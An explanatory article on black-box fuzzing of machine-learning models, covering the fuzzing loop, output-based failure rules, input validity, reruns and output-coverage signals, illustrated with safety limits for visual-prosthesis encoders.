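# Black-box fuzzing of machine-learning systems: finding failures from outputs alone and measuring their diversity

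## What black-box fuzzing of a learned model is

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program called a fuzzer generates or alters many inputs, runs the software on each one, and records the inputs that make it fail. In black-box fuzzing, the tester uses only the inputs and outputs, not the code or internal values. For roughly the first 25 years, testers used fuzzing mainly to crash ordinary programs. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied it to learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Their targets include image classifiers, driving systems, language models, and networks that turn camera images into electrical pulses for an implant in the eye or brain.

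### The loop

A fuzzer repeats one short cycle, often many thousands of times. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, used a compact version to test encoders for visual prostheses. An encoder of this kind takes an image and returns pulse settings for the electrodes of an implant. In the retinal version these are an amplitude, a frequency and a pulse duration for each electrode in a 15 × 15 grid. The encoder is the model under test, the thing the fuzzer probes, and one pass of the loop goes like this:

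1. Choose a seed, an input from which the fuzzer makes new ones. The seeds start out as ordinary images, and the more often the fuzzer has used one, the less likely it is to pick that one again.
2. Mutate the seed, which means applying one automatic alteration, such as a small rotation, a blur or a change of brightness.
3. Run the model on the altered image and collect the output.
4. Apply the failure rule, the test that decides from an output whether the model failed (software testers call it an oracle). Here the rule is a short list of physical safety limits, and the fuzzer records any image whose pulses exceed at least one of them.
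5. Keep the altered image as a new seed if it took the tests somewhere they had not been. Otherwise discard it.

After ten mutations of one seed the fuzzer chooses another, and it stops when it has used up a fixed number of tests.

Recording a failure and keeping a seed are separate decisions. An image that pushes the encoder over a limit can be useless as a seed because earlier images already produced the same kind of output. A safe image can be worth keeping if it led to pulses that no earlier test had produced, since mutating it may produce more new ones. The tester decides what counts as new output. Many fuzzers use some form of coverage, the share of predefined cells (such as ranges of output values) that the tests have reached at least once. The simplest fuzzers don't check for new output and keep mutating the original seeds until time runs out.

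### What the tester can see

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, classify fuzzers by how much information they take from each run. A white-box fuzzer analyses the inside of the program to work out which inputs would reach untested parts of it. A grey-box fuzzer collects partial information with little overhead, typically a record of which pieces of code ran. A black-box fuzzer uses only the input and the output. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the categories aren't always distinct in practice.

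A neural network's internals are its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations (the values that the network's units take on a particular input) and gradients (how fast the output would change with a small change to the input or to a weight). Black-box testing uses none of these. Much of the neural-network literature doesn't use the grey-box category. Downing and colleagues, for example, label any coverage measure that reads activations as white-box, although logging activations is close to what a grey-box fuzzer does with code. The boundary is also unclear on the output side, because some systems return only a label while others return a score for every possible label, and a fuzzer can do far more with the scores. Using the scores still counts as black-box testing if the system ordinarily returns them.

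Outside testers often have to work from outputs alone. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that a proprietary model from a third party often comes without its internals or its training data. If the model sits behind a commercial online service, each query also costs money, and Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019) designed their method in *DeepSearch* around that constraint. Output-only testing is also useful to people with full access, because it lets them compare models with quite different architectures on one scale. Where the outputs are physical quantities, the results are in units a clinician can read, such as microamperes.

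The tester has to decide which parts of the system the black box includes. Implants typically rely on firmware or hardware that clips, rescales or drops unsafe pulses before they reach tissue. A tester who measures the pulses after that stage may find no violations and still not know whether the encoder's output was safe. Downing and colleagues therefore checked the encoder's raw output.

### What changes when the target is a learned model

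Conventional fuzzing had a simple rule for failure. In the original experiments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a program failed if it crashed or hung, and otherwise it passed. It could pass even if it responded senselessly or quietly exited, according to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the group's page on the research.

A learned model rarely fails that way. A classifier that mistakes a 7 for a 1 returns "1" as quickly and in the same format as it returns a correct answer. The fuzzer needs other evidence that the answer is wrong, and that evidence is often unavailable. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, treat this as an especially bad case of what testers call the oracle problem, because people build such systems to answer questions whose answers they don't already know. Testers instead use partial rules, such as a safety limit or the requirement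 that a slightly rotated 7 is still classified as a 7.

Fuzzing a learned model also requires different inputs. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from beyond its expected range. Random bytes work well for a file parser but badly for an image classifier, because an image of static has no correct label to check the model's output against. Fuzzers for learned models are therefore mostly designed to keep their inputs meaningful, which takes a good deal of the engineering.

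The cause of a failure is harder to identify than the failure itself. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a failure as an incident in which the delivered service deviates from the correct one, and a fault as the root cause of a failure. In an ordinary program, the fault is usually a few lines of code that a programmer can change. A neural network has no such lines to change. The fault may lie in the algorithm, the model's design or the quality of the data, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that the remedy is retraining rather than debugging.

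Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer shows a fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues take a misprediction to imply one. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that an error need not mean that anything is broken, because no model can guarantee perfect accuracy. Some caution seems right, since one of the image networks in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments mislabelled 1,384 of 10,000 ordinary, unmutated test images. One more wrong label from that network would add little information. A group of wrong labels with something in common would be more informative, and so would a single breach of a limit that the model should never breach.

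The implant makes a convenient small example (the scenario is Downing and colleagues', the numbers are invented). Each pulse has two phases, and both must fit inside one cycle. With a phase duration of *p* milliseconds and a frequency of *f* hertz, the pulse is possible only if

2*p* − 1000/*f* ≤ 0.

Suppose that for a photograph of a bright window the encoder returns a duration of 6 milliseconds at 100 hertz. The pulse is impossible because it needs 12 milliseconds and the cycle lasts only 10. The photograph is therefore a failure, meaning an input whose output breaks the failure rule. The fuzzer then brightens the photograph by a thousand slightly different amounts, and each time the encoder returns almost the same impossible pulse. The log now holds 1,001 failures, but the thousand new ones are near-duplicates, failures so similar to another that they probably show the same fault. That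 fault might be a tendency, learned in training, to pair long pulses with high frequencies. Next, a photograph of a crowded street produces a total current above the implant's limit. This adds only one entry to the log but raises the number of probable faults from one to two. The faults are only probable because a black-box tester infers them from similarities between failures and cannot inspect the model to check.

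### From random characters to output-only testing

Fuzzing began in the 1980s, when noise on a telephone line garbled what Barton Miller was typing from home and, to his surprise, crashed the UNIX programs he was using. He put the problem on a list of projects for his operating systems class in 1988. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to 88 utility programs and crashed or hung between 24.5% and 33.3% of those they tried on each system.

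Later fuzzers added feedback. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, tracks which parts of the code each input exercises and favours inputs that reach new parts. AFL reports crashes, so it does not detect wrong predictions on its own. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) therefore added code that crashed the program whenever OpenCV, an open-source vision library, failed to find the face in a picture. They gave AFL a picture of a face to mutate, and it produced an image that was still plainly a face but that OpenCV failed to detect. In all, the team found seven bugs in four open-source packages.

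The system missed the face because of a bug in the code that renders images, not in the learned detector. Stevens and colleagues could trace the error because they had the source code. A black-box tester would have seen only that the system missed a face, and could easily have attributed the error to the model.

AFL's code-coverage feedback reveals little about a neural network, because the network multiplies the same matrices in the same order for almost any input, and very different images may run the same lines of code. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, replaced code coverage with activations, adding an input to the seeds if its activations lay more than a set distance from those of earlier inputs. They tried this on a digit classifier they had trained with deliberately unsafe arithmetic. The fuzzer found an input that produced a numerical error in each of ten runs, while random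 search, with 100,000 samples from each of ten starting points, never did. In their other main test, which used a less artificial flaw, they cut the precision of a classifier's arithmetic from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 standard test images, but the fuzzer found small alterations that made them disagree for 70% of the images it worked on.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), posted two months later in September 2018, introduced a fuzzer with mutations better suited to pictures (the conference version followed in 2019). Four of its eight mutations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and the other four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). Several rounds of shearing and rotation soon make a picture unrecognizable, so the fuzzer allows only one geometric change in each chain of mutations and limits how far the pixel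 values may drift. Xie and colleagues ran it on seven networks with six coverage criteria. Seven years later, Downing and colleagues adapted its mutations and its rule for choosing seeds.

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter both rely on values from inside the network, though Odena and Goodfellow found that the logits, the raw scores behind the final answer, or the layer just before them were often enough. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska had already tested networks from outputs alone in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They used a standard image-processing technique to extract a picture's features and guide the changes to it, and reported that they had not yet found a network that was safe. DeepSearch, which Zhang and colleagues posted in October 2019, uses prediction scores to guide its changes. It pushes pixels to the top or bottom of a small permitted range,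 keeps whichever setting moves the score towards a wrong label, and repeats this until the label changes or it reaches its query limit.

Meanwhile, the case for using a model's internals to guide testing weakened. Odena and Goodfellow had already cited a finding that 25 randomly chosen digit images activate nearly every neuron in a classifier, which makes full neuron coverage very easy to reach. Three years later, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between the leading coverage criteria and their estimate of how many faults a set of natural images revealed. In their tests, the variety of the input images was the better guide. Downing and colleagues prefer measures that track which ranges of pulse values the tests have reached, and how close the outputs have come to each safety limit or how far they have gone past it. These measures use neither activations nor gradients.

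### What researchers fuzz now

A search of five scholarly databases, extended through citations, found 125 primary studies of fuzzing AI systems from between 2018 and February 2026, including four from 2018 and 29 from 2025. Trained models are the most common target, with 59 studies. Another 38 studies fuzz the frameworks and libraries that models run on, and 14 fuzz the compilers that translate models for particular hardware. Thirteen fuzz whole applications, such as driving systems and agents built on language models, and one covers both a model and the system around it.

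Crashes and other runtime errors still appear in 33 of the studies, mostly where the target is a framework or a compiler, which can crash like any other software. Wrong or unstable predictions are the most common kind of failure, appearing in 49 studies. Only six studies report violations of a safety requirement, although researchers often justify the method by pointing to self-driving cars and medicine.

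For any target, the loop produces a list of inputs that broke a rule. The tester then has to determine from that list what fails and in how many different ways.

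## Deciding what counts as a failure

A black-box fuzzer needs a failure rule that works on outputs alone. Testers mostly use four kinds: a fixed limit on the output, a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, disagreement between models, and a judge model that compares an answer with a reference. Each kind has its own typical errors, which matter more in fuzzing than in ordinary testing because a search for inputs that break the rule also finds inputs for which the rule is wrong.

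### Fixed limits

The simplest rule is an inequality. Downing and colleagues set four inequalities as safety limits for their prosthesis encoders, and a safe output satisfies them all. As before, *f* is an electrode's frequency in hertz and *p* is the duration of each phase in milliseconds; *a* is the electrode's amplitude in microamperes (µA).

| Limit | Safe if | Retinal implant | Cortical implant |
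|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible pulse, per electrode | 2*p* − 1000/*f* ≤ 0 | no threshold needed | no threshold needed |
| Charge, per electrode | *p* × *a* − *Q* ≤ 0 | *Q* = 628 nanocoulombs (nC) | *Q* = 20.4 nC |
| Total current | sum of all *a* − *I* ≤ 0 | *I* = 6,000 µA | *I* = 3,600 µA |
| Active electrodes | number with *a* > 0, minus *N* ≤ 0 | *N* = 100 (of 225) | *N* = 30 (of 60) |

Suppose the retinal encoder sets one electrode to 50 Hz, 12 ms per phase and 40 µA. The period is 1000/50 = 20 ms, but the two phases need 24 ms, so the pulse breaks the first limit by 4 ms. Its charge is 12 × 40 = 480 nC, which is within the charge limit. Now suppose the encoder sets 80 electrodes to 80 µA with phases of 1 ms. Each electrode delivers only 80 nC, but together they draw 6,400 µA, which is 400 µA too much, and a tester who checked the electrodes one at a time would miss this failure.

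Whether an output breaks an inequality is unambiguous, so the errors come from the choice of limits. The retinal charge limit, for example, comes from the surgical manual of an existing implant, the Argus II, and depends on the size of its electrodes. A device with smaller electrodes would need a lower limit. Applying the inequalities literally also gives some odd results. The first does not include amplitude, so an electrode that delivers no current can still fail on timing. The fourth counts an electrode at a hundredth of a microampere as active. An encoder that responds to a doorway with safe stimulation that shows the patient nothing passes all four, because none of them tests what the patient sees.

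### Relations between outputs

Often the tester has no limit to check against and no known correct answer, but does know how two answers should relate. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines it as an implication that if the inputs are related in one specified way, the outputs must be related in another. In the paper's example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original text and "entailment" to a paraphrase of it. At least one of those answers must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. Other relations require the answers to differ, for example after the tester adds a negation.

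Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. They checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real.

False alarms most often came from the altered input. One mutation, meant to add a harmless misspelling, turned "capital" into "apitpul". Swapping "great" for "superb" is harmless in a factual question but can legitimately change the score when the task is to rate how positive a film review is. Comparing outputs caused further errors, because the small language model used to check whether two answers meant the same thing sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying so. Mathematical relations, such as the rule that a number and its negative have the same square, avoid these problems because they don't depend on wording.

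Metamorphic testing also misses failures when a model is consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues used labelled data to count how often this happened. In about 27% of tests, the answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held. In 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation broke, so the testing missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation broke, which checking the original answers alone would not have revealed.

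### Disagreement between models

A tester can also give the same input to several models and record a failure when they disagree. DeepXplore, an early test generator, does this with networks trained on the same data (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*). It uses gradients to find its inputs, but checking for disagreement requires only the models' predictions. Odena and Goodfellow applied the same rule when they compared a 32-bit classifier with its 16-bit copy.

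When only one answer can be right, disagreement between models proves that at least one is wrong, though not which one. It may not indicate any failure when several answers are acceptable. A more serious weakness is that comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all make, and similar training data tends to produce similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that one grading model gave on a medical benchmark, and found that three language models repeated them 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. Adding more models to the comparison therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

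### A judge model with a reference answer

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that passing and failing are harder to define for models that generate text or images, because many different outputs can be acceptable. If the tester has a reference answer, a judge model can be used to check whether a free-form answer agrees with it. Fuzzers then usually count a failure when the system answers the original question correctly and the mutated one incorrectly.

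A judge that looks accurate overall can still be poor at identifying failures. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. Its errors were mostly from being too strict, as it marked 10.8% of all answers wrong when they were correct and only 0.9% correct when they were wrong. A fuzzer would keep only the answers marked wrong, which were 37.9% of the total, so more than a quarter of its "failures" would have been correct answers.

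Incomplete references are one cause of strictness. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 66 overly strict verdicts and 5 overly lenient ones among 624 answers, mostly where the reference left out something acceptable. But for the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct. A tester therefore has to measure whether the chosen judge is too strict or too lenient on the task at hand.

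A judge may also disregard the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade strictly against them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judge was relying on its own answers rather than the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem may be much smaller in newer judges. It is still worth checking for when the correct answer has changed since the judge was trained.

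### Invalid inputs

Even with a perfect judge, a fuzzer can record failures caused by a bad test rather than by the model. A mutation may make the task impossible, for example by blurring a digit until nobody can read it, or it may change the right answer, for example by turning a 5 into a 6.

Ordinary programs often reject bad inputs. A square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even when it receives a photograph of a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. An unrealistic input, such as a picture of a green dog, can still be valid because an expert can recognize the dog.

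How much it matters that a test input is meaningful depends on the rule being tested. A limit on a visual implant's total current must hold for any image its camera could deliver, even a meaningless one, so a blurred picture can expose a real violation. But a rule about correct labels can only be tested with an input that still has the expected label.

Riccio and Tonella measured how often test generators meet that condition. They ran five generators on image classifiers and kept only the images that the classifier labelled differently from the expected label. They asked 220 people what the images showed, two per image, and excluded images when the two disagreed about validity. The table gives their results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original digit.

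| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten: valid | Handwritten: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | the compressed code of an image-generating network | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of an image-generating network | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
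| DeepJanus | the outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Changed labels caused more false failures than unreadable images did. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house-number images valid, meaning readable, but only 9% of those still showed the digit the tester expected, so about 8 in every 100 reported misclassifications were real. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the generators kept the label in at least 83% of valid images, though the sample was only 20 images per generator.

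Dola and colleagues had earlier reported a worse figure for validity itself, finding that an average of 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. Their validator was a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. It rejects any image it rebuilds badly, on the assumption that the image is unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella compared this validator with their human assessors. Among 93 DeepXplore digits on which the two assessors agreed, the validator rejected 65 that the assessors had accepted, and accepted the other 28, of which the assessors had rejected 18. It did far better on most of the other generators' digits, but the 42% is better read as a measure of unfamiliar images than of unreadable ones. This kind of validator also doesn't check whether the label has changed.

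### Keeping the tests valid

The simplest remedy is to limit the mutation. DeepHunter allows only one geometric change per chain. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes another limit for tests that come from image-generating networks, in which the fuzzer keeps each number in the network's compressed code within the range seen in training. Preliminary experiments showed that this limit was essential, but it was not sufficient. Across the datasets and settings, human assessors accepted between 23% and 100% of the failure-inducing images, and no generator produced more than 15 valid images with the right label from 100 attempts at house-number seeds.

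Another remedy is to give the mutated input to a second model that can do the task. If that model reaches the expected answer, the task is still possible and the answer probably hasn't changed. If it doesn't, the input may be invalid or hard, and a person has to check which. Discarding every such input would remove the failures that the two models share, which are some of the most interesting.

Mutated questions also need fact checks. If a fuzzer replaces a person's name with a description, the description must be true of that person and nobody else. *EMBERS* (2026), a fuzzer for systems that answer questions by searching the web, looks up such details before using them. In a human check of 384 of its inputs, 88.8% still contained the information needed to reach the answer.

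A sample of about 384 inputs estimates a percentage to within 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level, but testers should draw a separate sample from the failures, because invalid inputs may be more common there than among all inputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mutated inputs are invalid and all 100 are recorded as failures, while the model fails on 10% of the 900 valid ones. The log then holds 100 false failures and 90 real ones. A sample of all the inputs would show about 90% validity, even though more than half of the reported failures are false.

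### Repeated runs

Many language-model systems can give different answers to the same input, sometimes even when the parameter that controls randomness is set to zero. A single wrong answer after a mutation may therefore be an error that the system would also have made on the original input.

Screening the seeds helps, but chance can still cause failures. Suppose a system answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time. The question has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of passing three screening runs. Even if the fuzzer then leaves the question unchanged, the next run has a 20% chance of failing. *EMBERS* screens its seeds with three runs but runs each mutated input only once, so chance probably accounts for some of its failures.

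A fairer test is to rerun the seed and the mutated input equally often and compare how often each fails. If the seed fails in 1 of 20 runs and the mutated input in 12, the mutation very likely caused the increase. If they fail 4 and 5 times, the results don't show that the mutation had an effect. To save money, the tester can rerun only inputs that have already failed once, but should exclude that first failure from the count because the input was selected for having failed. Large campaigns need a stricter threshold. If a system errs 10% of the time regardless of the mutation, an input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing three times in three runs, so about ten of 10,000 inputs would do so by chance.

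Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 of their failing tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% in six or more, while 8% never failed again. But failing repeatedly did not show that a failure was real. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real ones failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad mutation. Rerunning a test cannot fix a question that a mutation has made impossible to answer, so the validity checks have to come first.

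If one excessive pulse or one forbidden action can do harm, a single confirmed breach of the safety limit is a failure even if the next 19 runs are safe. Testers then use the reruns to estimate how often the breach occurs.

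## Generating inputs and steering the search by outputs

Besides a failure rule, a fuzzer needs a way to choose inputs. An unguided fuzzer alters its seeds at random, while a guided one computes a signal after each run and uses it to choose where to search next. In black-box testing, this signal must come from the inputs and outputs alone, and there are several ways to compute it.

### A guided run in full

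Downing and colleagues' fuzzer keeps track of *S*, the current seeds, *V*, the inputs that have broken a safety limit, and *C*, the coverage reached so far, as a number between 0 and 1. These add some bookkeeping to the basic loop of choosing, mutating and checking:

1. Before the first round, if the signal needs it, the fuzzer runs the encoder on a separate set of images to find the usual range of each output.
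2. It computes *C* for the starting seeds, and counts those seeds towards the test limit.
3. In each round it makes ten mutants of one seed *s*. A mutant joins *S* only if it would raise coverage above *C*, and the fuzzer then updates *C*.
4. A mutant joins *V* if its output breaks any limit.

The fuzzer makes all ten mutants in a round directly from *s*, so each differs from *s* by only one alteration. It produces more heavily altered images when it uses a mutant as a seed and alters it again.

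An image in *V* can also enter *S*. This makes sense for safety limits, because altering an image that already breaks a limit may produce a worse breach, or one on other electrodes. By contrast, the classifier fuzzer of Xie and colleagues records a misclassified image but never mutates it again, and *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) follows the same rule. Once a classifier has the label wrong, further small changes would mostly add near-duplicates.

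As printed, Downing and colleagues' algorithm never checks the starting seeds against the limits. Implementations should add that check, because an ordinary photograph that produces an unsafe pulse is more worrying than an altered one that does.

### Choosing the next seed

Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues (2026), in *AdapFuzzer*, sort the existing ways of choosing seeds into four types: at random, by how recently a seed joined the pool, by how often the fuzzer has used it, and by clustering. Downing and colleagues use the third, with a formula from DeepHunter. Xie and colleagues wrote it for batches of images, but it works in the same way for single seeds:

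*P*(*s*) = 1 − *g*(*s*)/*γ*  if *g*(*s*) < (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ) × *γ*

*P*(*s*) = *p*ₘᵢₙ  otherwise

Here *g*(*s*) is the number of times the fuzzer has already used seed *s*, *γ* controls how quickly the value falls, and *p*ₘᵢₙ is its minimum. With *γ* = 20 and *p*ₘᵢₙ = 0.2, a new seed has a value of 1. The value is 0.75 after 5 uses, 0.5 after 10, and 0.2 from 16 uses onwards. The values don't add up to 1 across the seeds, so the fuzzer has to use them either as relative weights or as the probability of accepting a randomly drawn seed.

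Downing and colleagues print a different condition for the first line, *g*(*s*) > 1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ*γ*, which is almost certainly a misprint. With the same numbers the right-hand side is −3, so the first line always applies, and the probability reaches zero after 20 uses and then goes negative. Putting brackets around 1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ changes the condition to *g*(*s*) > 16, but this gives every new seed the minimum of 0.2 and heavily used seeds even less, so the inequality must also be reversed. They also describe the weighting as depending on how often a seed has led to new violations, whereas the formula counts only how often the fuzzer has chosen it. Anyone reproducing the method should start from the original formula and check the published code.

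Even the correct formula spreads effort unevenly because it keeps a separate count for each seed. A mutant that joins the pool starts again from zero, so a productive starting image can keep supplying new descendants. Vekariya and colleagues cap the number of mutations for each starting image and all its descendants at 100. They compared three selection rules on four image datasets, using every correctly classified test image as a starting seed, and measured the share of those images that led to at least one failure. The share averaged 78% with the cap, 65% with DeepHunter's formula, and 7% with TensorFuzz's rule, which chooses among the five newest seeds and one random one. On photographed house numbers, however, the cap made almost no difference (48.8% against 48.1%).

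A fuzzer can also vary how many mutations each seed gets. Downing and colleagues give every chosen seed ten. Xie and colleagues give more to images that still have room to change, which they estimate as

*β* × 255 × (number of pixels) − (sum of all pixel changes so far),

where *β* is the permitted fraction of the full brightness range. An image that is already close to its limit would mostly produce mutants that the fuzzer has to reject.

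### Two signals built from output values

Downing and colleagues tried eleven ways of running the search. The two that did best overall divide output quantities into bins and count the bins the tests have reached.

The simpler one is VO-KMOC (violation-output K-multisection output coverage). The tester first notes the lowest value, *lo*, and the highest, *hi*, that each output takes on the profiling images. The range is then split into *K* equal bins, numbered from 0, so that bin *k* runs from *lo* + *k*(*hi* − *lo*)/*K* up to the start of the next bin. Coverage is

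Cov(*S*) = (bins that at least one input in *S* has reached, added up over all outputs) / (*K* × number of outputs).

The retinal encoder has 675 outputs, three for each of its 225 electrodes, so ten bins per output give 6,750 cells. If an electrode's amplitude ranged from 0 to 100 µA in profiling, an output of 43 µA reaches the fifth bin. A later output of 47 µA falls in the same bin, but 52 µA reaches a new one.

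VO-KMVP (violation-output K-multisection violation proportion) divides each quantity by its safety limit before binning it, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. For charge, the ratio is *p* × *a* divided by *Q*. For timing, it is the time the pulse needs divided by the time available, or 2*p* divided by 1000/*f*. The electrode from the earlier example, at 50 Hz, 12 ms and 40 µA, has a timing ratio of 24/20 = 1.2 and a charge ratio of 480/628 = 0.76. With ten bins between 0 and 2, these fall in the seventh and fourth bins. Placing a bin boundary at exactly 1, here between the fifth and sixth bins, prevents any bin from mixing safe and unsafe outputs.

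With *A* limits on the whole array, *E* limits on each electrode and *n* electrodes, the formula is

Cov(*S*) = (bins reached for whole-array limits + bins reached for per-electrode limits) / (*K* × *A* + *K* × *E* × *n*).

The retinal implant has two limits on the whole array (total current and number of active electrodes) and two on each of its 225 electrodes (timing and charge). With ten bins per limit, for example, the denominator is 10 × 2 + 10 × 2 × 225 = 4,520 cells.

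Each test produces 452 ratios, and each ratio falls into one bin, so the first test covers exactly 10% of the 4,520 cells. After that, an image becomes a seed if it reaches even one new cell. Only 20 of the cells concern the whole array, so the search rewards small changes on single electrodes far more than a new level of total current. A tester who cares mostly about total current could give it more bins.

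Downing and colleagues present VO-KMVP as a way to push outputs towards their limits and find the most severe violations. The formula does this only indirectly, because an unusually low ratio fills a new cell just as an unusually high one does. The outermost bins also include all values beyond their edges. If the bins stop at 2, a charge of three times the limit and one of thirty times the limit fall in the same cell, so the fuzzer does not favour the second. One variant, VO-KMVP-V, counts only the bins at or above 1. Another, VO-VCC, has two bins per ratio, one for safe values and one for unsafe ones.

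VO-KMOC's printed formula has no bins for values outside the profiled range, so an amplitude higher than any seen in profiling would not increase coverage unless the program assigns it to the top bin.

Coverage percentages also can't be compared between devices. The cortical encoder varies only amplitude and holds frequency and duration constant, so each electrode's timing ratio never changes. If a tester includes the timing limit, nine of each electrode's ten timing cells are unreachable.

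### Combinations that separate bins miss

Both signals bin each quantity separately. Suppose earlier tests gave one electrode a 12 ms phase at 30 Hz and a 1 ms phase at 100 Hz. Both pulses fit within their cycles. A new image now produces a 12 ms phase at 100 Hz, which needs 24 ms, but the cycle lasts only 10 ms. This electrode adds nothing to VO-KMOC, because earlier tests had already reached that duration and frequency. It does add to VO-KMVP, because its timing ratio of 2.4 is far above the earlier ratios of 0.72 and 0.2.

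VO-KMVP can register this combination only because the timing limit already contains both quantities. Suppose one image has overcharged electrode 17 and another has overcharged its neighbour, electrode 18. If a third image overcharges both by similar amounts, and everything else falls in bins already reached, it adds no coverage. The fuzzer records the violation but doesn't keep the image as a seed, so the fuzzer is less likely to reach a pattern in which three or four neighbours exceed the limit together. In principle, ten tests could reach 100% coverage on either signal if each landed in a new bin for every quantity, even though nearly all combinations would remain untried.

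Binning all the outputs jointly would solve this, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of outputs. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) gives the example of 50 bins per dimension, which makes 2,500 cells in two dimensions. Ten bins for each of the retinal encoder's 675 outputs would make 10⁶⁷⁵ cells.

In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) divided every dimension of several simulated environments into bins to form a joint grid, then counted the cells that their fuzzer reached. In a driving simulator, the fuzzer reached 8% of the cells with 5 bins per dimension, but only about 0.01% with 100 bins. In a game with three cooperating agents, the share with 100 bins was around 10⁻¹⁸. On a grid that large, almost every test reaches a new cell, so a fuzzer that kept every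 such test as a seed would search almost at random.

### Co-domain coverage

*Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) uses only the class that a classifier predicts and the probability it assigns to that class. The method places these outputs in a grid with one row for each of *N* classes and one column for each of *M* equal ranges of probability. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a picture of a ship "truck" with probability 0.689. With ten columns, the picture goes in the "truck" row at column 6, counting from 0, because 0.689 × 10 is 6.89, which rounds down to 6.

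Coverage is the number of occupied cells divided by *N* × *M*. A second version allows up to *k* inputs in each cell and divides the number of inputs placed in the grid by *N* × *M* × *k*. Neither version can reach 100% with a fine grid. For example, with ten classes the top probability is at least 0.1, so the first ten of 100 columns stay empty in every row.

Gupta and colleagues chose this signal after looking at where an image classifier's mistakes fell on the grid. The classifier labelled 94.22% of its test images correctly, mostly with high probability. Its errors were spread over a much wider range of probabilities, and it wrongly predicted some classes far more often than others. A search that fills the whole grid therefore has to reach the regions where mistakes are common.

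Their fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, starts from correctly classified images and applies changes that should preserve the label. If a new image is valid and adds to coverage, the fuzzer adds it to both the seeds and the final test suite. Otherwise it discards the image, even if the model misclassified it. Downing and colleagues' method records every violation, whereas CoDoFuzz limits the suite to *N* × *M* × *k* images. The limit keeps out many near-duplicates, but it can also exclude failures that have little in common. The row shows only the predicted class, so if the model calls both a ship and a horse "truck" with probability 0.68, the two images count toward the same cell's limit. Adding the expected class as a third dimension would separate them but require *N* times as many cells.

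The method is of little use when a system returns only a label, because the grid then has just one column, and ten images can fill it for a ten-class model.

### Quality-diversity search

A tester can also choose the dimensions of the grid. In quality-diversity search, the fuzzer assigns each test to a cell based on a few chosen features and scores it by how close it came to failing. It keeps the best-scoring test in each cell, and these tests form the archive. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as a cycle of picking a stored solution (here, a test) at random, modifying it, evaluating the result and assigning it to a cell. The new solution stays if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.

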